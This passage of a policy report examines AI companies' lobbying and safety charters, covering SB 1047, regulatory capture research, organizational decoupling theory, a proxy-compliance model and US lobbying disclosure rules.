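Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has defended his political giving in similar terms. He and his wife Anna gave $25 million to the super PAC Leading the Future, and he later told staff that he had no plans for a second gift of that size (Stan, 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*). Brockman told *WIRED* that his donations served OpenAI's mission. In an earlier New Year's Eve post, quoted in The Verge's *OpenAI's president is a Trump mega-donor*, he wrote that the couple's contributions reflected support for policies that advance American innovation and for "constructive dialogue" with government.

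The donations could serve the mission if faster innovation brings the benefits of AI to more people and dialogue gets safety concerns heard. Brockman has also spoken in favour of oversight. In a July 2026 interview with Shontell (2026), *What it's like to be a founder of the most high-stakes startup*, he called a proposal by Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis "quite good". Hassabis wants an AI overseer modelled on FINRA, the private body that regulates US stockbrokers under government supervision. Brockman said that a "vacuum slows everyone down", because companies cannot make good decisions when they don't know the rules or whom to talk to.

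Leading the Future described its aims more in terms of what it was against. Fortune (2025) reported that the group promised at its launch to oppose policies that "stifle innovation" or help China gain superiority in AI. Almost any binding rule could fit that description, depending on who is judging.

OpenAI regards the gift as personal and says it neither directs Leading the Future nor has visibility into its operations. This is compatible with Brockman's account, since a person can advance an employer's mission privately. But by appealing to the mission, Brockman invites others to judge the gift by it. They could, for example, ask whether the candidates the group supports would vote for an overseer like the one he praised.

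### Ball's case for private governance

Hassabis's proposal resembles earlier ones in which private organizations regulate and government supervises them. Jack Clark co-wrote one of these, *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020), while he worked at OpenAI, before he co-founded Anthropic. The paper proposed global markets of private regulators. It argued that public regulation adapts much more slowly than AI develops, and that governments have little money to improve it.

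*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) sets out a detailed plan for the United States. Ball, a policy researcher at several think tanks, acknowledges that AI could make cyberattacks and fraud possible on a very large scale, and that researchers do not fully understand how the systems work or how to control them. He doubts that a single government regulator could keep up with these problems.

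Under Ball's plan, the government would authorize several private bodies to certify AI developers. A developer could choose to join one, which would check that it met a heightened standard of care. In return, the developer would gain protection from tort claims (civil lawsuits for harm) when customers misused its models. The bodies would compete so that different methods of oversight could be compared.

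Ball also has a technical objection to laws like SB 1047, which apply only to models above some threshold of size or cost. Since AI improves quickly, a threshold that covers only the leading models today will later cover smaller firms that may be unable to comply. Thresholds can also miss important models. Many were set before "reasoning" models, which gain much of their ability from extra training after the main run, and would not have covered them. Ball would instead regulate the company as a whole, including its internal practices and the models it does not release.

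A company that held this view could oppose SB 1047 without contradicting a safety mission, because it would be proposing another way to check on developers. The plan's main weakness is that joining is voluntary, so a careless developer could stay out and accept the risk of lawsuits. Certifiers that compete for clients might also lower their standards, though Ball includes safeguards against this. A company that cites such a plan should want the certification as well as the legal protection.

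### The critics' case

Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, argue that companies can use safety work itself to resist regulation. They borrow the legal scholar Tim Wu's distinction between avoiding a law and changing it. Wu's example of avoidance was file-sharing software designed to escape copyright law, and his main example of change was lobbying. Yew and Judge think companies can also use safety techniques to change the law.

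Their clearest example is how companies describe tests for dangerous capabilities. Companies call the tests rigorous, which makes voluntary policies based on them look dependable, but also call the science of testing young, which makes binding law look premature. They then fund research to improve the tests, which lends the voluntary policies further credibility. OpenAI called risk evaluation "nascent" in a 2023 submission to the US government. Amodei wrote in a letter on SB 1047 that the immaturity of the field "is a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early".

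Yew and Judge argue that a claim about safety can weaken a law whatever the speaker intended. They do not call the techniques useless, and they are careful about accusing companies of pretext because that accusation can depend on motives. A safety claim that weakens a law can also be correct. Anthropic conceded in 2026 that its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, and a policy that a company can revise within weeks may suit immature tests better than a statute. This argument against a statute becomes suspicious if no amount of progress in testing would be enough.

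Critics often describe the larger danger as regulatory capture. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines this as a policy outcome that results from industry influence and goes against the public interest. Under this definition, unsuccessful lobbying is not capture, and neither is a bad law that industry did not influence.

In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues conducted 17 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes with AI policy experts. Most of the experts worked in US government, universities or think tanks, and four interviews were with people at European or British organizations. The researchers did not contact anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. They showed interviewees a list of ways industry can influence policy and asked which were most relevant.

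| Channel of influence | Interviews that named it (of 17) |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting: shaping which problems and solutions policymakers consider | 15 |
| Advocacy: meetings, events and other direct lobbying | 13 |
| Influence through academic research | 10 |
| Information management: withholding or selecting what policymakers learn | 9 |
| Status: deference to technical experts and executives | 7 |
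| Influence through the media | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | 4 |

The low count for donations predates the AI super PACs of 2025 and 2026. Most interviewees did not think that industry had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI, but most worried that it would obtain weak rules or none. Only three discussed the older idea of capture, in which established companies seek strict rules to keep out competitors.

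The experts disagreed about why companies sometimes support regulation. One thought that some companies sincerely put public health and safety first. A former congressional staffer suspected that large companies wanted to write their existing practices into law, which would add little to their own costs while competitors had to catch up. Wei and colleagues add that companies are often much less supportive of regulation in private than in public, but they base this on press reports, not on their interviews.

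Fear of capture can also be a reason to oppose a safety bill. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns that lawmakers rushing to protect the public will turn to the dominant technology companies for expertise. The resulting law may serve those companies' own interests.

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) tests for one form of capture, in which companies gain an advantage by giving regulators large amounts of technical information. It analyses 2,664 written comments about AI from people and organizations to US federal agencies. In comments of equal length, businesses supplied less evidence than universities, government bodies and civil society groups, which cited more research and more legal sources. Companies therefore do not seem to dominate written comments through the amount of evidence they supply, though they may do better in private meetings, which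 the study did not cover.

Other researchers have searched news articles about AI for established patterns of corporate capture. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*, they found 27, and the techniques resembled those of the tobacco, drug and oil industries. But a company with a sound objection to a bill would also meet officials, fund research and speak to reporters, so it is hard to infer a company's reasons from its tactics alone.

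### Four tests

Sincere and self-interested companies can lobby through the same channels and even use the same words, but they should differ in what they offer legislators and in what they do when a bill changes.

| Test | Evidence of a principled objection | Evidence of a contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| Did the company offer a workable alternative? | It proposed wording that legislators could adopt and that dealt with the same risk | It preferred a different law that nobody was close to passing |
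| Does it object to details or to any binding rule? | It accepts the bill, or one like it, after changes | It finds a new objection whenever legislators meet an old one |
| Do its private requests match its public ones? | Its letters and meetings ask for what it says publicly | It asks officials to remove what it praises in public |
| Does its position follow its costs or the risk? | It accepts a costly rule that would reduce a serious risk | It supports only rules that it already meets or that fall on others |

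The details can be the most important part of a bill. A company might accept every duty in a bill and ask only that the penalties be removed, which would make the duties voluntary in effect. Applying the second test therefore means asking what the bill would still do after the company's changes. It also helps to follow a company across several bills, because a single objection rarely shows whether the company would accept any rule at all.

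The best evidence for the third test comes from documents that a company did not expect to become public, such as the paper OpenAI sent to EU officials in 2022. The paper's argument about GPT-3 is in tension with Altman's call for licensing eight months later, but does not strictly contradict it, since someone could want licences for much more powerful systems and still think GPT-3 did not need strict rules. Trade associations further complicate the test, because a company can stay silent about a bill while its association lobbies against it, as Microsoft did with SB 1047.

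A rule's burden on a developer is hard to separate from its effect on risk, because a rule strong enough to reduce risk usually burdens the developer. The informative cases are those in which concern about the burden and concern about risk would lead a company to take different positions. A company that endorses a rule it already follows may be sincere, but the endorsement is weak evidence because the company has little to change. The same caution applies whether a company supports or opposes a safety bill.

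### SB 1047 at OpenAI and Anthropic

California's SB 1047 is a useful example because OpenAI and Anthropic were both building the kind of model it covered, yet reached different conclusions about it. A company could have accepted the bill's documentation requirements and still had substantial objections, so opposing it did not necessarily mean opposing regulation in general. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, describes the bill as a narrow measure that required baseline documentation and review, but it also exposed companies to lawsuits and, at first, would have created a new state agency.

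Anthropic fairly clearly passes the test of offering a workable alternative, since its proposed amendments were specific enough for Senator Wiener to adopt several. OpenAI's alternative was federal regulation, which Altman had already supported the year before when he called for a federal licensing agency. But there was no federal law to take the bill's place, and a veto would leave the largest models without the rules OpenAI said it wanted.

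The second test is harder to apply to Anthropic than its eventual support for the bill suggests. Anthropic asked that the state hold off penalties until a catastrophe had happened or was imminent. This would have removed much of the bill's preventive force, although the threat of liability would still have given developers a reason to be careful. Anthropic also argued that the science was too young, which could have counted against almost any prescriptive law. But it did not use the argument that way, since it came to favour the amended bill and later endorsed SB 53.

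OpenAI's objection that frontier AI was a federal matter applied to any state law of this kind. Its support for the 2025 moratorium suggests that it wanted to avoid state regulation more than it wanted federal regulation. But its later choice of SB 53 as a model suggests that it could accept a state law with lighter requirements. It praised SB 53 only after the governor had signed it, when opposition could no longer stop it from becoming law.

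There is little evidence of what either company requested in private. OpenAI publicly opposed SB 1047 and reportedly lobbied for a veto, so its known private conduct matched its public position. Its public and private positions on SB 53 may have differed. OpenAI did not formally oppose that bill, but The Verge's *OpenAI’s president is a Trump mega-donor* counts it among the companies that lobbied against it. Lehane's letter to the governor, which asked for other ways to comply, may explain the discrepancy, because one observer could call it lobbying against the bill and another could call it a request for changes. Records of the companies' meetings with legislators and the governor's staff would help, but they are not public.

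There is also no published estimate of what SB 1047 would have cost either company. Both had already written safety frameworks, so requiring one would have added little cost, but outside audits and possible lawsuits would have been new burdens. Their costs would probably have been similar, so direct costs are unlikely to fully explain why their positions differed. Anthropic may have taken the risks more seriously. It may also have expected to gain more from a reputation for supporting regulation, and nothing in its letters can rule that out.

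### Scoring promises and scoring lobbying

To establish a lasting gap between a company's mission and its politics, someone would have to apply the same tests to many bills and companies, because a single bill is not enough evidence. Researchers have done something similar for the companies' promises about their own conduct.

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies agreed to eight voluntary commitments negotiated by the White House. These included testing models, protecting them from theft and reporting their limitations. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no items based on their wording. A company received a point for each item that its public documents showed it had fulfilled. Two researchers independently scored every item using material published by the end of 2024. They agreed on about 76%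 of the scores, and the whole team discussed the rest.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Meta scored 67% and Apple came last with 13%. The weakest area was the security of model weights, the files someone would have to steal to copy a trained model. Eleven companies scored zero there, and the average was 17%. (The results section gives 22.9%, but only 17% fits the companies' individual scores.) The next weakest was encouraging outsiders to report problems, at 34%. No company received the point for helping citizens understand the technology, and only Google and Inflection received the point for empowering their trust and safety teams.

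A company could score zero because it broke its promise or because it published no evidence of keeping it. It could also earn a point even if its other conduct worked against the same promise. Meta, for example, received credit for protecting children through its partnerships with child-safety organizations, although Wang and colleagues note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

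These scores measure policy-practice decoupling but almost entirely omit lobbying. None of the 30 items concerns a company's position on legislation. Wang and colleagues used only what companies published about themselves and excluded leaks and press reports, where evidence of lobbying often appears. OpenAI could therefore earn the highest score for a period in which it opposed SB 1047. The companies had said they intended to follow the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force, but had not promised to support such regulations.

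The think tank InfluenceMap scores companies' lobbying on climate policy. Its analysts divide the subject into questions, such as whether a company supports carbon pricing or emissions standards, and look for evidence in sources including the company's website, its submissions to governments and press reports. They score each piece of evidence on a five-point scale from strong opposition to strong support. Their benchmarks come from climate science and from the policies governments have proposed to meet the goals of the Paris Agreement.

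InfluenceMap turns these marks into a score from 0 to 100 for the company's own lobbying. It separately scores the trade associations the company belongs to, and combines the two scores into a grade from A+ to F. It also measures how intensively each company lobbies, to distinguish firms that occasionally comment on climate policy from those that campaign constantly.

A similar index for AI would fill several gaps in the SB 1047 example. It would track companies across many bills and count an association's opposition as part of a silent member's record. The public comments that Tran and colleagues collected could provide some of the evidence.

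The main difficulty in building an index would be choosing a benchmark. Climate analysts can start from an agreed temperature goal, but AI policy has no equivalent. In 17 interviews by Wei and colleagues, experts named 14 different goals for regulation, although preventing harm came up in 15 of the interviews. An index could instead compare each company's conduct with its own published requests. For instance, analysts could check whether OpenAI supports bills that contain what it requested in its 2026 agenda. But a company that had asked for very little could oppose most safety laws and still score well, so the index would also need some outside standard.

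An index could list executives' personal donations beside a company's grade without counting them in it. Counting Brockman's gift in OpenAI's grade would treat it as the company's act, but omitting it entirely would hide one of the largest sums connected with the company's leadership.

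## Why can a safety charter and contrary lobbying last in the same company?

A lab whose lobbying conflicts with its safety charter could end the conflict by changing either one. Organizational researchers have several explanations for why companies often change neither. In some, leaders mean to mislead outsiders. In others, nobody planned the gap, or the people who could close it have reasons to leave it alone. This research is mostly about town councils, share buybacks and corporate social responsibility, so its predictions for lobbying by AI labs are still guesses.

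### Different audiences

Most large organizations depend on groups that want incompatible things from them. Brunsson (1986), in *Organizing for Inconsistencies*, argued that an organization can satisfy several of these groups at once because it produces talk and decisions as well as products. Its talk can reflect one group's values, its decisions another's and its actions a third's. Brunsson called this hypocrisy but thought it was useful to organizations that face conflicting demands.

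The evidence came from Swedish local government. In a town Brunsson called Runtown, voters wanted large investments, but the council could afford only one. Before an election, the leading politicians ranked 44 projects, put a new school at the top and promised to build it as soon as possible. A few weeks after the election, they ranked it next to last on a new list. The following year's budget left the school out, and the only project the town carried out that year was a new town hall. In less than a year, the council had supported many projects, most of them only in speeches, lists and budgets.

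An AI lab also has audiences that want different things. The researchers it hopes to hire may want caution, its investors want products, and some officials want the country to stay ahead of China. If Brunsson is right, a lab would stress safety to researchers and competitiveness to those officials. The charter might also make the lobbying easier. Brunsson suggested that talking in favor of one thing helps an organization do the opposite. His example was Sweden, where a liberal government carried out the country's most extensive socialization of industry after 44 years of socialist rule. Legislators may likewise be more receptive to a lab's objections to a safety bill if the lab has a reputation for caution.

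OpenAI's record fits this only in part. It argued for lighter rules in Brussels and for licensing in Washington. But Altman made his licensing request and his remark about leaving Europe in public and in the same month, so OpenAI was hardly keeping its messages to the two audiences separate.

Runtown also separated its inconsistencies in time, alternating between periods of open conflict and periods of agreement and action. OpenAI supported a moratorium without federal rules in 2025, then praised state laws in 2026. This could be a similar alternation, or the company could have changed its mind. How it responds to the next costly bill would help show which.

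Voters elect a council to represent conflicting groups, while a company has more freedom to choose whom it depends on. Brunsson expected companies to become more like councils as they came to depend on the state. This probably applies more to AI labs than to most firms, because the labs sell to governments and need permission to build data centres.

### Separate departments

A company can contradict itself even if each person in it acts consistently. Brunsson pointed out that this happens easily when different departments produce the talk, the decisions and the action. At a lab, safety researchers would normally report to a head of research, who might judge them by the dangers they find and the safeguards they build. Lobbyists would report to a head of policy, who might judge them by whether costly bills fail or change. If only the chief executive oversees both departments, neither has to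 reconcile its work with the other's. The division of labour may also leave each department knowing little about what the other does, an effect the sociologist Diane Vaughan called structural secrecy.

Labs publish little about how they judge their lobbyists, so the evidence is indirect. In 2025 Microsoft's chief scientist publicly disagreed with the moratorium on state laws while the company's lobbyists were reportedly urging the Senate to adopt it. At OpenAI, the head of mission alignment objected on X to the company's subpoenas. In both cases, someone close to the science or the mission apparently did not control the political decision, although people disagree in every company, whatever its structure.

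Creating a safety office might not help. Bromley and colleagues cite the accounting scholar Michael Power, who saw new internal units for managing outside audits as a possible sign of decoupling. Such a unit can do its job well while the rest of the organization stays the same. A lab could hire a capable team to write the reports California requires and give that team no say over its lobbying.

If separate departments are the main cause, the gap should be smaller where the same executives are responsible for both safety and politics. Anthropic is some evidence for this. Amodei himself wrote its August 2024 letter on SB 1047 and the essay against the moratorium, and its scaling policy treats advocacy as part of safety. But one person can also act inconsistently. Some Runtown politicians supported measures in the town's governing committee and then voted against them in the full council, because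 they thought the council's purpose was to show disagreement.

### Faking compliance and muddling through

Crilly and colleagues tried to find out when a gap is deliberate. They grouped 17 multinationals into twos and threes by industry and size. All 17 had adopted social responsibility policies, but in each group at least one firm carried them out more consistently than the others. Between late 2005 and early 2007, the researchers interviewed 169 executives and 190 outsiders, mostly from campaign groups and local communities but also from regulators, unions and investment funds.

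To estimate how easily firms could hide their conduct, Crilly and colleagues asked outsiders to rate companies from 1 to 10 and compared their ratings with those of a professional rating agency. The outsiders rated banks and food companies too generously, which suggested that those firms could hide a lot. The outsiders knew more about chemical companies, whose emissions data are public. The researchers then looked for combinations of conditions that went with each outcome.

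| Outcome | Conditions that went with it | Clearest cases |
|---|---|---|
| Faking it: the firm deliberately leaves its policy undone | Outsiders cannot easily check; managers see the policy mainly as a way to limit risk, and disagree about the firm's responsibilities | 3 firms |
| Muddling through: a gap that the firm's leaders did not intend | Outsiders disagree about what the firm should do, and so do its managers | 3 firms |
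| Carrying out the policy for business reasons | Outsiders cannot easily check, but managers see opportunities in the policy | 2 firms |
| Carrying out the policy because of shared values | Outsiders disagree, but managers agree about the firm's responsibilities | 3 firms |

Firms used the information gap to fake compliance only where managers saw little to gain from complying. Two of the food companies had about the same opportunity to hide noncompliance, but one treated social responsibility largely as branding, while the other carried out its policy because it wanted suppliers, communities and governments to trust it.

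Firms also acted without a clear plan where they could hide very little. At one technology company, regional managers interpreted the policy in their own ways, and one of them withdrew from a project with an education ministry, citing a lack of local acceptance. At another, a campaigner who had visited the company's factories in China thought headquarters knew too little about conditions there. Local managers may have acted deliberately, but the company's leaders had not planned what they did.

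AI labs could fake their safety testing because outsiders cannot easily check it. Their politics look more like muddling through, which happens when people disagree about goals. Experts gave Wei and colleagues 14 goals for AI regulation, and people inside the labs evidently disagree as well. If that disagreement explains a lab's lobbying, its positions should vary between legislatures without a clear pattern. Steady opposition to binding rules in every legislature would need another explanation.

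Agreement among managers does not always lead a company to carry out its policy. At one mining or energy company in the study, managers agreed on a narrow idea of their responsibilities and did little to carry out the policy. Similarly, a lab whose leaders all think that safety means the safety of their own models might lobby against outside rules without contradicting that view. These patterns are only suggestive, since Crilly and colleagues observed few firms over a short period, and the two routes to decoupling they identified did not explain many instances of it.

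### Promises without deadlines

Share buybacks give harder evidence because researchers can compare the number of shares a company said it might buy with the number it bought. *Decoupling Policy from Practice* (Westphal and Zajac, 2001) studied 412 large and medium-sized US companies. Between September 1986 and December 1990 they adopted 544 buyback plans, up from 148 in the previous five years. But in an average year under a plan, a company bought only 9% of the shares available under it. At that rate, it would have bought less than half of them after five years. The plans did not say exactly when the company would buy.

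Companies bought back less stock when the chief executive had more power over the board. Westphal and Zajac combined several measures of power, such as whether the chief executive also chaired the board and how many directors had joined after the chief executive took over. Companies also bought back less when they shared directors with companies that had not carried out their own plans. Executives may have learned from these connections that they could announce a plan without following it. The effects were small. When the chief executive's power was one standard deviation higher, purchases were about 0.4 percentage points lower, compared with an average of 9%.

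A company can benefit from adopting a plan it never carries out. In *Symbolic Management of Stockholders*, Westphal and Zajac (1998) studied more than 400 corporations over ten years, looking at plans that were supposed to tie executives' pay to shareholders' interests. Many companies adopted such plans but never made a grant under them. Investors still reacted favourably, and these companies were less likely to make reforms that would have reduced the chief executive's control over the board.

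For AI labs, this suggests that promises are weaker where the chief executive dominates the board, and that a published safety framework may prevent stricter rules even if the lab does not follow it. But a promise to benefit humanity includes nothing measurable, unlike a buyback plan, which states a number of shares. The comparison with buybacks works better for a lab's promises to test its models than for its lobbying.

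### Offices and codes as compliance

When a law is vague, the organizations that must obey it help decide what counts as compliance. The sociologist Lauren Edelman made this argument in a 1992 article on US civil rights law. The law banned discrimination but did not clearly define it, so employers had to work out how to comply and how to measure compliance, according to *Organizations and Law*, a discussion of Edelman's work on the academic podcast Talking About Organizations. Edelman also thought the law dealt more with procedures than with results, and that the government enforced it weakly.

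Many employers responded with equal-opportunity offices, written rules against discrimination and grievance procedures. Creating visible structures like these, which signal conformity whether or not conduct changes, is called symbolic compliance. The structures can do good, for instance when an office hires people who believe in its purpose, but they can also leave practices unchanged. Westphal and Zajac describe a case study by Edelman and colleagues in which an affirmative action officer at a small liberal arts college issued policy statements that met the legal requirements while preserving discretion over hiring and promotion.

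Edelman and colleagues later found that federal judges increasingly treated such structures as evidence of compliance, often without examining whether they worked. In 1998 the Supreme Court held that an employer could defend itself in some sexual harassment cases partly by showing that it had taken reasonable care. In practice, that often means having a policy and a complaints procedure, which many employers already had by 1998.

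AI regulation has begun in a similar order. Labs wrote safety frameworks in 2023 and 2024, and California's SB 53 then required large developers to publish one. If Edelman's account applies to AI, regulators and judges will tend to ask whether a lab has a framework and follows its procedures more often than whether its models are safe. A lab would also have a reason to lobby for laws that recognize what it already does. OpenAI's 2025 request that California accept other ways to comply fits this prediction closely. OpenAI could reply that this avoids duplicated work, which would be a good answer if the other rules were equally strict.

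### When visible compliance is cheaper than safety

*Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) uses a mathematical model to show how a company could rationally meet every visible requirement and still do too little about harm. In the model, a vendor sells an AI system to a customer, the deployer. The vendor chooses how open the system is to checking and how much to spend on preventing harm. The deployer sees both choices and decides how closely to monitor the system. A regulator can penalize the vendor if usable evidence of harm emerges.

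| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| t and t̄ | Auditability, or how open the vendor makes the system to checking (from 0 to 1), and the minimum that customers require |
| e | Mitigation: how much the vendor lowers the probability of harm |
| m | How much the deployer monitors |
| θ and q | The probability of harm without mitigation, and with it: q = θ − e, but never below zero |
| p | The probability that usable evidence emerges: p = 1 − exp(−αt − βm), where exp is the exponential function |
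| α and β | How strongly auditability and monitoring raise p |
| Δ | Additional exposure to penalties from independent audits |
| λF | The scale of penalties that depend on evidence |
| s | The deployer's cost of switching to another vendor |
| κ and δ | The deployer's exposure to harm, and the share of it that evidence lets the deployer recover; switching costs reduce this share to δ/(1 + s) |
| kₜ, kₑ and kₘ | How steeply the costs of auditability, mitigation and monitoring rise; each costs half of k times its square |
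| B | The vendor's benefit from the sale |

After a sale, the vendor's payoff is

B − ½kₜt² − ½kₑe² − λF × q × (p + Δ).

Auditability above the minimum, t̄, costs the vendor money and makes penalties more likely, so the vendor stops there. Mitigation also costs money but reduces expected penalties, so the vendor adds more until a further increase would cost as much as it saves. If we count the harm as one unit of cost, the best level of mitigation for society is 1/kₑ or θ, whichever is smaller. Burnat and Davidson call it proxy compliance when the vendor exactly meets the visible minimum but mitigates less than is best for society.

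Switching costs make the problem worse. A deployer that cannot easily leave gains little from evidence against its vendor, so it monitors less and evidence becomes rarer. In the extreme case it does not monitor at all, and the vendor chooses

e = (λF ÷ kₑ) × (1 − exp(−αt̄) + Δ), up to a maximum of θ.

With some monitoring, the formula needs another term because the vendor knows that mitigation will also make the deployer monitor less.

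Suppose Tarn, the invented developer, sells to customers who are completely locked in. The numbers here are also invented. Harm would cost society $10 million, which counts as one unit of cost, and has a 50% chance of happening without mitigation (θ = 0.5). The penalty is also $10 million (λF = 1), and kₑ is 2.5, so the best level of mitigation for society is 0.4. If harm occurs, the documents Tarn publishes to satisfy its customers create a 20% chance that evidence of it will emerge. The table leaves out the cost of the documents because it is the same in every column.

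| | No independent audits (Δ = 0) | Some audits (Δ = 0.5) | Thorough audits (Δ = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a penalty if harm occurs | 20% | 70% | 100% |
| Mitigation Tarn chooses (e) | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Remaining chance of harm | 42% | 22% | 10% |
| Cost of mitigation | $0.08 million | $0.98 million | $2.00 million |
| Expected penalties | $0.84 million | $1.54 million | $1.00 million |
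| Tarn's total cost | $0.92 million | $2.52 million | $3.00 million |

Without audits, mitigating at the level best for society would cost Tarn $2.2 million, including the remaining penalties, so it does much less. With thorough audits, doing that little would cost it $4.28 million, so the higher level becomes cheaper. Tarn publishes the same documents in every column, so someone who reads only those cannot tell whether the chance of harm is 42% or 10%.

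Burnat and Davidson give an example in which harm has a 60% chance without mitigation. The chance falls to 37% with high switching costs and no independent audits, to 27% if switching becomes easier, and to zero if strong audits are added. They did not fit these numbers to any real market. They also warn that an audit can itself become a ritual if the auditor and the company share an interest in looking rigorous.

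Outside checks have had similarly mixed results at nonprofits. Brandtner (2021) compared a survey of nonprofits' management practices with what their websites said about them. Evaluation and professional staff made organizations less likely to embellish, but inconsistencies were still common.

Burnat and Davidson take the rules as given and do not discuss lobbying, but a vendor in their model would have a motive for it. A law introducing thorough audits would raise Tarn's costs by $2.08 million, so Tarn could spend anything less than that to defeat the law and still save money. It could lobby this way without changing its safety documents. It would also have more reason to resist audits than rules requiring it to publish what it already publishes.

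That explanation is consistent with OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047, which required audits, and its later praise for SB 53, which did not. OpenAI's 2026 request for mandatory federal testing is harder to explain this way, unless the company expected the tests to be mild or cared more about the preemption that would follow.

### Lobbying that everyone can see

Much lobbying is public, so concealment cannot explain how a company keeps a safety charter while opposing a safety bill under its own name. It could still explain a gap between the charter and lobbying through less visible channels, such as trade associations, 501(c)(4) groups and private meetings.

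In *Decoupling in a Different Way*, Desai (2026) argues that organizations under outside pressure avoid writing formal policies about practices outsiders can see, which keeps expectations low and leaves them free to change course. Desai tested this by studying community policing policies at police agencies across a country. Agencies that used community policing more were more likely to have a formal policy on it, but the link was weaker where they faced competing pressures. Powerful stakeholders did not appear able to make agencies adopt policies more readily.

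This may be why safety charters say so little about politics. If a lab wrote down which kinds of safety law it would support, critics could hold it to that position, and it would have less freedom in responding to the next bill. The comparison with the police is imperfect, because an agency might be proud of its community policing and still not want to commit to it, whereas a lab may just be embarrassed about opposing a safety law. The comparison works better for labs that support a bill, since they can endorse one law without promising to endorse another.

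OpenAI's advocacy statement of June 2026 is a partial exception, but it left OpenAI free to decide which bills counted as strong safety standards.

A visible gap between a lab's safety charter and its lobbying may also last because officials do not mind it. In *Do Policymakers Mean What They Say?*, Ramoglu, Jayasekera and Soobaroyen dispute the usual assumption that policymakers expect organizations to take the practices they promote seriously. They argue that some policymakers promote rituals without meaning what they say. An official who asked for voluntary safety commitments mainly to be seen doing something would have little reason to compare them with a lab's lobbying, far less than an official who wanted binding rules.

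### Deception or drift

A company deceives people if someone who approves a public statement knows it is misleading and wants outsiders to believe it. It drifts if separate decisions create a gap between its statements and its conduct that nobody chose. Drift can turn into deception, since repeating the old statement is harder to excuse once someone has told the company's leaders about the gap. Leaders may also defend the lobbying openly and sincerely think it serves the mission. Even if they are wrong, this is neither deception nor drift.

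The result alone seldom shows which of these happened. A firm cannot legally announce a larger buyback than it expects to carry out, according to *Stock Repurchases And False Signals*, a study that surveyed financial executives. But an unfinished buyback does not prove that the firm lied, since it may have needed the money for a lawsuit or a price war. Westphal and Zajac accept that such needs arise, but think they could not explain the pattern found across hundreds of firms. There are too few large AI labs for that kind of argument, so the evidence would have to come from inside them.

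Approval records would be especially useful for telling drift from deception. If the same executives approved a pledge to support strong safety standards and, in the same month, told a trade association to defeat them, it would be hard to call that drift. If the communications team cleared the pledge, the policy team cleared the lobbying and nobody compared the two, drift would be the better explanation. If staff opposed a bill in an internal memo only because of its cost, and the company then opposed it in a public letter only on safety grounds, that would suggest deception.

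The history of a lobbying channel could also help show whether the conflict with the charter is deliberate. A company may have joined a trade association decades ago and never reviewed the association's positions on AI, in which case the conflict looks unintended. It would look much more deliberate if the company stopped spending under its own name and moved the money to a group that does not disclose its donors, just after reporters began to ask questions.

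Crilly and colleagues judged whether firms had carried out their policies partly by looking at managers' performance reviews and at how the firms made strategic decisions. One could ask similar questions about a lab. Does anyone responsible for safety review its position on a bill before lobbyists present it? Can a lobbyist get a good review for helping to pass a strong safety law, or only for stopping an expensive one? If nobody has the job of comparing the lobbying with the mission, the two can diverge without anyone deciding to deceive. Leaders may also prefer not to give anyone that job, but only records of the choice could show this.

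In *Timely hypocrisy*, Christensen and colleagues discuss four forms that hypocrisy can take over time: aspiration, deferment, evasion and re-narration. These can be applied to a lab by checking whether it moves towards what it promised, keeps postponing it, avoids it, or starts to describe the promise differently. Dropping safety from a mission statement might be re-narration, though a company may also shorten its mission for innocent reasons.

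A lab's response to a clear internal warning would probably be the best evidence of whether the gap between its charter and its lobbying is accidental. If the gap came from drift, leaders who learned of it should want to fix it or at least explain why they thought the lobbying was right. If they changed nothing, gave no reason and restricted access to the relevant records, it would be much harder to believe that the gap was still an accident.

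## What do employees find out about their company's political activity?

Staff need to know about their company's lobbying before they can warn their leaders that it conflicts with the company's charter. Most people at an AI lab build, test or sell models and never meet a legislator, so they have to learn about the company's politics from public records, colleagues or the press.

### What the law makes public

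The US Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 requires companies that employ lobbyists to report to Congress every quarter. A company gives one total for its lobbying spending, rounded to the nearest $10,000, and lists the topics it lobbied on, its lobbyists, and the chambers and agencies they contacted. It does not have to give its position on a bill, attach the amendments it drafted or name the officials it met. The Act counts people as lobbyists only if they spend at least a fifth of their time for the company on lobbying, so a chief executive can meet several senators without being named in the report.

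| Record | What it shows | When it appears | What it omits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal lobbying report | Total spending, topics, bodies contacted, lobbyists' names | 20 days after each quarter | Positions, draft amendments, names of officials |
| Super PAC report | Spending, and donors who gave more than $200 in a year | Monthly or quarterly in election years; sometimes only twice a year otherwise | Who funded a group that appears as a donor |
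| California lobbying report | Payments, and the bills and agencies lobbied | A month after each quarter | Positions, draft amendments |
| Tax return of a 501(c)(4) group | Total income and spending | Up to almost two years after a gift | Donors' names |
| EU transparency register | Yearly spending within a band, laws followed, association memberships | Once a year | Positions, spending on each law |

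Super PAC reports can also come too late for voters. Super PACs had until December 3 to report donations made in the last 20 days before the November 2026 election.

State disclosure rules vary. New York collects lobbying reports every two months. Colorado and Iowa require lobbyists to declare their position on a bill, so such a rule appears workable. In California, legislative staff publish bill analyses that list declared supporters and opponents, and an employee may find a trade association their company belongs to among them.

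A trade association's lobbying report does not show which member asked for what. Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) counts trade associations' lobbying alongside that of 11 companies, which gives a better idea of the scale but does not link requests to members. Outside lobbying firms also file separately. OpenAI paid one, Miller Strategies, in early 2026, according to the Revolving Door Project, an advocacy group, so an employee would need to look up that firm's reports as well as OpenAI's.

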